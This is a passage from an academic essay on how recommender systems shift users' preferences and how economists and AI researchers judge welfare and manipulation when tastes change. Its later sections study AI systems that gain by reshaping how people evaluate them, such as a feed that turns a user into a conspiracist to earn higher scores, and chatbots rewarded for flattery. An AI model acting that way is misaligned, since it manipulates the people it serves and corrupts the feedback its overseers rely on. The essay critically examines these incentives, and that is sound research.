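where a higher β means that she picks what she likes more reliably. They then train a neural network on records of what the system offered and what users chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, the choice rule turns these into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the records. To forecast the effect of a new recommender system, they let it make recommendations to the model, draw a choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

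The estimates depend on the choice rule. Suppose the list contains equal amounts of chess and music, and a user who used to pick chess 73% of the time now picks it 98% of the time. If β is 1 throughout, her preference for chess over music has grown from 1 unit to 4. But if β has risen from 1 to 4, her preference hasn't changed and she has only become more consistent in acting on it.

Carroll and colleagues accept that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. When they gave the network a slightly wrong choice rule, it still estimated preferences well but predicted choices less accurately, so a modeller could notice the mistake. A modeller would have no such clue in the chess example, because both explanations predict the same 98%.

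The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. These users adopt preferences partly for convenience, moving towards ones they expect the system to satisfy, an idea from a theory by the economist Douglas Bernheim and others. Curmei and colleagues object that the study gives no evidence that this theory describes people who use recommender systems. The researchers also made users more predictable near certain preferences, so a system that plans ahead could perform better by moving users towards them. Because the simulation assumes that preferences change, its results cannot show whether real users' preferences do.

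To discourage harmful shifts, Carroll and colleagues define some shifts as "safe", meaning only that they trust these shifts not to be especially harmful. One safe case is no change at all, and another is the change that would happen under random recommendations, which they call natural. The penalised system values users' choices by their current, initial and natural preferences, and maximises the sum of the three values. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

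| System | Worth by current preferences | Worth by initial preferences | Worth by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system without a penalty got the most engagement, but the value of users' choices, judged by their initial preferences, was slightly negative. Adding the penalty made this value positive and reduced engagement by about 30%. Much of the improvement was to be expected, because the measures in the last two columns are part of what the penalised system was trained to maximise.

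The method still worked when the system trained only on the network's imitation of users, which is a more informative result. That penalised system scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 when tested on the simulated users themselves. The network's estimates ranked the systems correctly but were too high for the one without a penalty. Judged by natural preferences, that system's recommendations had an estimated value of 1.48 and a true value of −1.83.

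Using a random feed as the baseline for natural preference change is also questionable, because random recommendations influence preferences too. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations of mere exposure, they pulled strong preferences towards the average of all the items on offer, which few people would call natural development.

### Tests on real people

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, fitted a model to listening records from the music service Deezer, where they work. They object to a moving preference vector because someone who discovers one band need not like her old favourites any less. In their model, the listener's vector stays fixed, and each play of a song temporarily reduces the distance between her and that song:

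d(t) = d₀ − λ·Σ_j (t − t_j + c)^(−1/2)

Here d₀ is the initial distance, t_j is the time of an earlier play, λ measures how strongly plays affect her, and c limits the effect of very recent plays. The distance cannot fall below zero. If we ignore c, a play from four days ago counts half as much as one from yesterday. Her interest is a quadratic function of the distance, so it can rise as a song becomes familiar and then fall as she tires of it. The team's earlier paper, *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), describes this pattern as growing familiarity combined with growing tedium.

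Sguerra and colleagues call the process learning, but it also fits consumption capital well, because past plays form a fading stock that changes what the next play yields. They assumed that the vectors were fixed and the curve was quadratic, and they took the rate of forgetting from research on memory. They estimated the positions of listeners and songs, the strength λ for each listener, and the shape of the curve from about 1.5 million encounters between 3,600 people and 878 newly released songs.

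The task was to predict whether a listener would play more than 80% of a song left out of her training data. The model's balanced accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting that she would do the same as last time scored 59.9%, and three other models scored about 58%.

None of these rival models let tastes change, so the result does not favour fixed tastes over changing ones. A direct comparison would fit both kinds of model to the same listening data and then test their predictions for other songs. If 20 plays of one metal song move a listener's taste vector, she should become more interested in metal generally and perhaps less interested in folk. In *Ex2Vec*, those plays change only her interest in that song, and *Ex2Vec* lists this as a limitation. If her interest did spread to other metal songs, a defender of fixed tastes could still account for it by adding a stock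 of consumption capital for the whole genre.

Many recommendation algorithms assume that a user's average rating for each kind of item stays the same. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this fixed-preference assumption in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, though they did not fit a rule for how preferences change. They randomly assigned people to read the same 50 comics in different orders. One group of 40 alternated between five genres, and another of 38 read all ten comics in one genre before starting the next.

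Average ratings for three of the five genres were higher in the alternating order, by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a nine-point scale. The differences for the other two genres were smaller and not statistically significant. People who read comics every day preferred the blocks, while the others preferred to alternate, but these groups had only 16 to 23 people each.

This is good evidence against fixed average ratings, but not against stable tastes in Stigler and Becker's sense. Under a fixed utility function, the tenth political cartoon in a row can still be less enjoyable than the first. Liu and colleagues say they have not identified the cause. In the block order, each genre also came at a different point in a session of up to half an hour, so tiredness could have lowered the ratings of whichever genre came last.

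### Drift and resistance in recent models

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a system that treats preferences as fixed while its users' preferences drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the system still learns what its users like, but systems that experiment less can polarise them. The drift is again an assumption. As Lankireddy and colleagues note, Yehuda Koren used data to estimate how preferences drift over time in 2009, but such estimates don't show that recommendations caused the drift.

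Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who notice the drift and resist it. A user's opinion lies between −1 and 1. With values from one of their simulations, and leaving out the influence of other people, it changes as follows:

- If she clicks: 0.4 × initial opinion + 0.1 × current opinion + 0.5 × recommended opinion
- If she ignores the recommendation: 0.8 × initial opinion + 0.2 × current opinion

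Suppose she starts at −1 and the system always recommends 1. One click moves her to 0. If she ignores the next two recommendations, she moves back to −0.8 and then to −0.96. If she clicks on every recommendation, she settles at about 0.11.

A reactive user becomes less likely to click each time she finds that her opinion has moved too far from where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would push her past her limit, she eventually stops clicking. Without social influence, her opinion then returns to −1. If the people around her keep clicking and she gives their average opinion the weight that her own current opinion had above, her opinion settles at about −0.78, because the recommendations still influence her through them.

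Complete withdrawal is partly built into the model, because the user can reduce her clicking but never increase it again, even after her opinion recovers. The results come from theory and simulation and include no estimates from real users.

The user's utility function is fixed even though her opinions change. It adds up the benefits of clicking and subtracts a penalty for ending up far from her initial opinion. If each click is worth 1 and there is no social influence, she does better in the long run by ignoring everything than by clicking on everything when the benefits of clicking get less than about 53% of the weight. The function resembles Becker and Murphy's metautility function, except that she also cares directly about staying close to her initial opinion.

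Papers from 2026 still use the word "preference" in incompatible ways. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures "preference drift" in Amazon reviews by combining changes in the categories a user reviews, changes in her average rating, and the share of items that are new to her. It concludes that preference evolution is a dominant pattern. But someone who buys a different detective novel every month would get the highest possible score for new items without any change in taste. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) instead estimates a user's preference for a film genre from that genre's share of her past choices. It leaves changing preferences to future work, even though its estimate can change with every film she chooses.

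### Prediction without a theory of preference

Modellers can reply that they do not need to settle what a preference is. Carroll and colleagues use the word for a hidden quantity that explains behaviour at a given moment, and they accept that nobody can check it directly. They argue that if a model predicts behaviour well, people can have some confidence in using it to find harmful shifts before a company releases a new system. For example, an engineer can forecast that a new feed will keep people up until three in the morning without knowing whether they will have a new want or a new habit.

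This is a good defence of forecasts about behaviour, but the penalty for unsafe shifts also depends on how the model represents the person. Suppose that after a month of exposure, chess is worth 3 to the viewer, up from 1 at the start, and music is worth 2. If the model represents this as a change in taste, chess is still worth only 1 by her initial preferences, so the penalty applies when the system recommends it. If the model represents it as a gain in skill and values chess at her current skill, her preferences have not shifted and there is no penalty. Both models predict that she will choose chess, but a system trained with the first might steer her back to music. Carroll and other co-authors returned in 2024 to the question of which preferences a system should serve.

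## Judging welfare and manipulation under each description

Two models can predict the same choices for the chess viewer but imply different conclusions about her welfare. After a month of exposure, she picks chess, worth 3 to her, over music, worth 2. If her tastes are fixed and her skill has grown, one utility function covers both dates. Her evenings were worth 2 when she watched music and are worth 3 now, so she has gained 1. If her tastes have changed, each date has its own utility function. By her new tastes, chess is worth 1 more than music, but by her old tastes she is watching something worth 1 when she could watch something worth 2. As with Pollak's free concerts, an economist then has to decide which tastes to use to judge her welfare.

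### What choices cannot show about a habit

A fixed function guarantees a single answer, but the viewer's choices may not reveal it. Suppose that each unit of her chess stock S also costs her k, whatever she watches:

U(chess, S) = 1 + 2S − kS and U(music, S) = 2 − kS

The term k lowers the payoff of both options equally, so it doesn't affect which one she picks. She still picks music when S is 0 and chess when S is 1. But her gain from the habit is now (3 − k) − 2, or 1 − k.

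| | Chess | Music | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the month | 1 | 2 | 2, from music |
| After the month, k = 0 | 3 | 2 | 3, from chess |
| After the month, k = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, from chess |

When k is 2, she chooses chess every evening and is worse off than before she had seen any. Music now gives her nothing, perhaps because an evening without chess leaves her restless. In each state she makes the same choices as a viewer whose k is 0, so we cannot tell from them whether her addiction is harmful or beneficial in Becker and Murphy's sense. The model of phone use has a similar term, φs, for the direct effect of the habit stock on utility. This term drops out of the equation for time spent on apps.

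Researchers would learn more by letting the viewer choose, before the month begins, between a feed with chess and one without. They would first describe to her what chess will be like with practice and what the habit will do to her other evenings. If she expects to use the app for ten months and values each month equally, ten months of music are worth 20 to her. One month of unskilled chess and nine of skilled chess are worth 1 + 9(3 − k), or 28 − 9k. She should accept the chess only if k is below about 0.89, and the amount she would pay to get or avoid it would give a closer estimate of k. Researchers could also ask people who already have the habit what they would pay to be rid of it.

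Both methods assume that people know what they are choosing. A description may not convey what the habit is like, as with Paul's transformative experiences, and someone who already has the habit may have forgotten how much she used to enjoy music. Having the viewer rate whole evenings before and after she forms the habit would be a useful check if she used the scale the same way both times.

### Informed users and mistaken ones

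Stigler and Becker claim that an informed heroin user would be worse off if prevented from using the drug. This claim depends on the user having chosen the exposure. They point out that some people may take no heroin because they foresee the harm, so anyone who still takes it has compared a life with the habit to a life without it. The claim does not carry over to a viewer who never chose her exposure. With k at 2, she would have refused the month of chess if the app had given her the choice.

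People who do have a choice may also choose badly. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the premises that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that they know this and try to manage it. An earlier version, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), explains how cues lead to these mistakes. In a "cold" mode, a person considers all her options and their consequences, including how using the drug now will affect her later self-control. In a "hot" mode, a cue has fixed her attention on the high, and she uses the drug whatever her preferences are. The more she has used it, the more likely she is to enter the hot mode.

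To apply this to the viewer, we can let chess be worth 1 and music 2 throughout. After a month of exposure, the sight of a chessboard puts her in the hot mode on four evenings in ten. She watches chess on those evenings, so she averages 1.6 per evening instead of 2.

Bernheim and Rangel's evidence comes from addicts' behaviour. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months. Some addicts say they are making a mistake even while they are using. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. The strongest evidence is that reminding a recovering addict of consequences he already knows about can stop him from using for a while. The reminder gives him no new information, so it must work through attention or something like it. The support for this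 last observation comes partly from descriptions of addicts' lives rather than from experiments.

The theory offers a clear standard of welfare, because the person's underlying preferences stay the same and only her mistakes vary. Bernheim and Rangel find that in some circumstances a government should subsidise an addictive substance even though people use too much of it. One likely reason is that a tax takes money from people in the hot mode without stopping them.

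However, the standard is unclear wherever the line between the two modes is unclear. We can call the viewer's chess a mistake only if we already know that she prefers music. If she picks music for tomorrow's playlist and then watches chess, her plan and her action conflict, but we can't tell from this which is the mistake. Someone who plans to stay at home every Friday, but is glad each time that friends drag her out, seems to be wrong in her calmer moments, when she makes the plan.

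Time-inconsistent choice raises the same difficulty. A smoker who always plans to quit tomorrow smokes too much by the standard she applies to future days, but the right amount by the standard she applies to today. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, finds a case in which nobody has to choose between these standards. In Dong's model, a present-biased person who has used an addictive good heavily cannot avoid excessive use in the future. Someone who has used little can avoid it, but only with a strict rule under which one small lapse leads to a full relapse. For any equilibrium without such a rule, there is one with it that makes some of the person's successive selves better off and none worse off.

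### Small steps between old tastes and new ones

A person's successive selves usually do not all agree. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares an economist judging welfare in this situation to someone measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this problem explains why economists kept assuming fixed preferences for so long. His solution is to study how preferences change.

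He calls preferences adaptive if, whenever a person who is used to x prefers y to x, she still prefers y once she is used to y. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. The chess viewer's preferences are adaptive, but this doesn't settle her case, because she prefers music when she is used to music and chess when she is used to chess.

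Von Weizsäcker's idea is to ask whether a series of small changes, each welcome when it comes, could lead from one position to the other but not back. Take a viewer who watched c hours of chess and m hours of music a week last month, and who now ranks any new mix (c′, m′) by

q·log c′ + (1 − q)·log m′, where q = c/(c + m)

Whether she is used to 2 hours of chess and 8 of music or to 9 of chess and 3 of music, she would refuse a direct switch to the other mix. But she would welcome replacing 30 minutes of music with 42 minutes of chess each month, and ten such changes take her from the first mix to the second. No series of welcome changes leads back, because with this formula she welcomes a change only if it increases her total hours. The total therefore ranks the second mix, at 12 hours, above the first, at 10, although her tastes change every month.

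Von Weizsäcker proves more generally that no series of welcome changes can end where it began if preferences are adaptive, more of everything is always better, and two further technical conditions hold. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) also presents the converse, so this way of judging welfare works only if preferences are adaptive.

The conditions matter. In an example of his with three options, which we can call chess, cooking and music, a person's ranking depends on what she is used to:

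| Used to | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Cooking | Chess | Music |
| Cooking | Music | Cooking | Chess |
| Music | Chess | Music | Cooking |

These preferences are adaptive, but a feed could move her from chess to cooking, then to music and back to chess, and she would welcome each change as an improvement.

Even when the conditions hold, the method uses only the person's rankings at each date, so it cannot detect a loss like kS. Von Weizsäcker's simple proof, which is meant to give the intuition, assumes that people get the most from any mix once they are used to it. A harmful habit can break that assumption. With k at 3, the viewer would get 1 from her first chess videos and nothing from later ones, and her choices would not show this drop.

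Von Weizsäcker also assumes that people would rather have a series of improvements than stay where they are, even if they know their tastes will change along the way. This is plausible for rising incomes, but less so for an app that increases someone's use from 10 hours a week to 12, because people disagree about whether more use is better. He counts it as an advantage of markets that entrepreneurs can introduce products that most people would reject beforehand and approve of afterwards, while critics of recommender systems object to much the same process.

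### Preferences about preferences

The viewer may have her own view about which tastes she should have. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that such views should decide the matter. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom cooking. Similarly, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. People also care about how their preferences change, and generally welcome changes they bring about themselves through learning or practice.

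If the viewer has long wished that she enjoyed chess, the month benefited her, and a system that protected her old tastes would prevent a change she wanted. Ashton and Franklin raise this objection to the 2022 proposal to penalise preference shifts, because the proposal ignores whether a user wants to change. They suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation will change someone should ask for that person's consent first, much as film classifications warn people about what they will see.

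Consent would protect the viewer with k at 2 only if the system could predict that loss and told her about it. Ashton and Franklin also accept that a system could first change what she wants to want, and then obtain her consent to the rest, though they think preferences about what to want are fairly stable. A fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. Von Weizsäcker objects that similar proposals by other economists bring back fixed preferences at a higher level. If the higher preferences can change as well, we again have to decide whether to use the old or the new ones.

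### An AI system that can change how people judge it

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI system that can change the standard by which a person evaluates it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward function, which scores each action. In the paper's model, the scores depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and the system's actions can change θ.

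In their main example, a system decides each day whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The next day, he is a conspiracy theorist if it did and his original self if it didn't.

| | Score for a day with conspiracy theories | Score for a day without |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Each Bob applies his scores to every day, including days when he would be the other Bob. Over ten days, constant conspiracy theories are worth −1,000 to the original Bob and 1,000 to the conspiracist. Leaving Bob alone is worth 100 to the original Bob and −1,000 to the conspiracist. If each Bob scores only the days on which he exists, constant conspiracy theories total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, since Bob is the original for one day and the conspiracist for nine. Leaving him alone totals 100.

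Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a designer might give the system. Two more of their examples help show the weaknesses of these standards. In one, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. In the other, a third system can show clickbait. Users enjoy it at first, but it makes them think less of the whole feed.

| Standard | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
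|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is each day | He becomes a conspiracist | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final | Bob as he ends up | He becomes a conspiracist | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Bob as he starts | Left alone | Would keep him a conspiracist if he started as one |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | Left alone | Pushes Derek into poetry |
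| Constrained real-time | Bob as he is each day, with all influence on him forbidden | Left alone | Forbids welcome influence too |
| Myopic | Bob today, ignoring the future | Left alone | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of Bob, chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob he could become | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

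Under ParetoUD, the last of these, the system may act only in ways that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction. It must not choose one of these actions if another is better for some version and worse for none. Carroll and colleagues note that this extends a test proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, under which people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. In Bob's case, the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories, so the system may not act.

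Recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to the real-time standard, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple case in which a person can change from one version of herself to another but not back, that such a system will change her if it plans far enough ahead and the new version is easier to please on average. Planning less far ahead removes some of the incentives to change her but increases the incentive to show clickbait. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers are closer to the final standard, which rewards flattery.

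They conclude that each of the eight standards either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They argue from counterexamples with invented scores, and their verdicts rest on intuitions that they acknowledge readers may not share. The counterexamples are enough to show that none of the eight is safe in every setting, but they don't show how often each would fail with real users.

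No formula that uses only the scores could do better in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge a tired woman, Diana, off her sofa. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10, while energised Diana scores them at 100 and −100, the same numbers as in Bob's case. Many people who would protect the original Bob would side with the energised Diana, but any rule based only on the numbers must give the same result in both cases.

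Bob's choices, like the viewer's, also don't determine the level of his scores. If we subtract 100 from both of the conspiracist's scores, he still prefers conspiracy theories, 0 to −200. But the ten-day total under the real-time standard falls from 800 to −100, so the system should now leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues recognise that adding the scores of different selves assumes a common scale. If the two Bobs could report their scores, each would have a reason to exaggerate.

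### Does a fixed utility function remove the conflict?

Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if Bob has only one reward function, with θ as an input. A defender of fixed tastes might propose this in reply, since U(x, h) takes a person's history as an input in the same way. The obvious way to use such a function is to score each day by that day's θ. This is the same as the real-time standard, and optimizing for it turns Bob into a conspiracist.

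They also prove that once a designer has chosen any way of scoring whole histories, she can rewrite the problem with a single fixed reward function. One such function reproduces the real-time standard, another the initial standard and a third the final standard, and they still lead to different conclusions about Bob. So the designer has to decide whose scores count before she rewrites the problem, and the rewriting hides that decision unless someone states it.

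A fixed function removes the conflict if it describes something true about the person. Suppose the chess viewer, fully informed, would rank a life with the chess habit against a life without it the same way before and after the month. We can then judge both lives by that one ranking, and we only have to find out what k is. Bob is different, because each version of him rejects the other's life. An economist can still fit both versions with one function by including his history, but that function ranks the two lives differently depending on his history, so it can't serve as a single measure of his welfare.

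The description can therefore change what a system should do even when the viewer's choices are the same. If she gained skill and k is 0, ten months on a chess feed are worth 28 and ten months of music are worth 20, so ParetoUD permits the chess feed. If her tastes changed, the chess feed is worth 30 by her new tastes but 10 by her old ones, so ParetoUD forbids it.

### Judging the way a preference changes

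*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks for the missing information in how the change came about. It considers people whose moral judgements shift between sessions, and separates legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may ignore. A change that reflects well-formed preferences is a good candidate for a legitimate one. If someone has stopped considering some of the information in front of her, the system might do better to keep to her earlier judgements. The paper concludes that alignment requires understanding the mechanism of change. This seems right, but it makes judgements of welfare depend on the question that choices alone could not settle.

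Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that designers should govern the whole path along which preferences develop. They hold that interaction partly creates people's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values, so no system can leave them untouched. In their view, a good path is coherent and grounded in knowledge, limits manipulation, leaves the person more capable, and is one she endorses on reflection.

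Unlike the scores, these criteria can distinguish Bob from Diana, because only Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs. But the criteria can conflict, and some of them raise the earlier question again. The conspiracist may endorse his new life after long reflection, and Kanwal and Tran would then have to explain why his reflection counts for less than his original self's.

### Manipulation without a change of preference

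A recommender system can manipulate someone whose tastes never change. An app could label every chess video as a favourite of the viewer's friends when none of them has seen it. If she now expects 3 from chess and gets 1, she loses 1 an evening until she stops believing the labels. The app could also give her a habit with k at 2 without telling her about its harm, and she would lose 1 an evening for as long as the habit lasted. Or it could put a chessboard on her screen when she is most likely to enter the hot mode. In the earlier example, she would lose 0.4 an evening this way. We can measure all of these losses with one fixed utility function.

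Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outsider deliberately changing someone's preferences without her permission, whether secretly or not. Taken literally, this would exclude the false labels, which change beliefs. But their definition of preference is broad, and they note that work on preference manipulation often concerns beliefs as well. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in θ from the start. They also don't need to show that software intends anything, because they define a system as having an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy makes her evaluations develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Good teaching can also meet that definition, so meeting it doesn't show that the influence is manipulative.

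Whether a platform has changed its users' fundamental preferences therefore does not settle whether it has manipulated them. Manipulation may leave those preferences unchanged, and a good chess teacher may, without manipulating a pupil, give the pupil a love of the game that he or she had hoped to acquire.

The distinction still affects what a critic has to show. We can ask what the viewer would have chosen had she known the truth, if the app misled her, or whether she would have accepted the habit with full information, if it gave her a harmful one. But if the app changed her fundamental preferences, she may reject the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards, even with all the facts both times. A critic can then object that the app changed her without her permission. To show that it also left her worse off, the critic would have to explain why her old preferences should count for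 more than her new ones.
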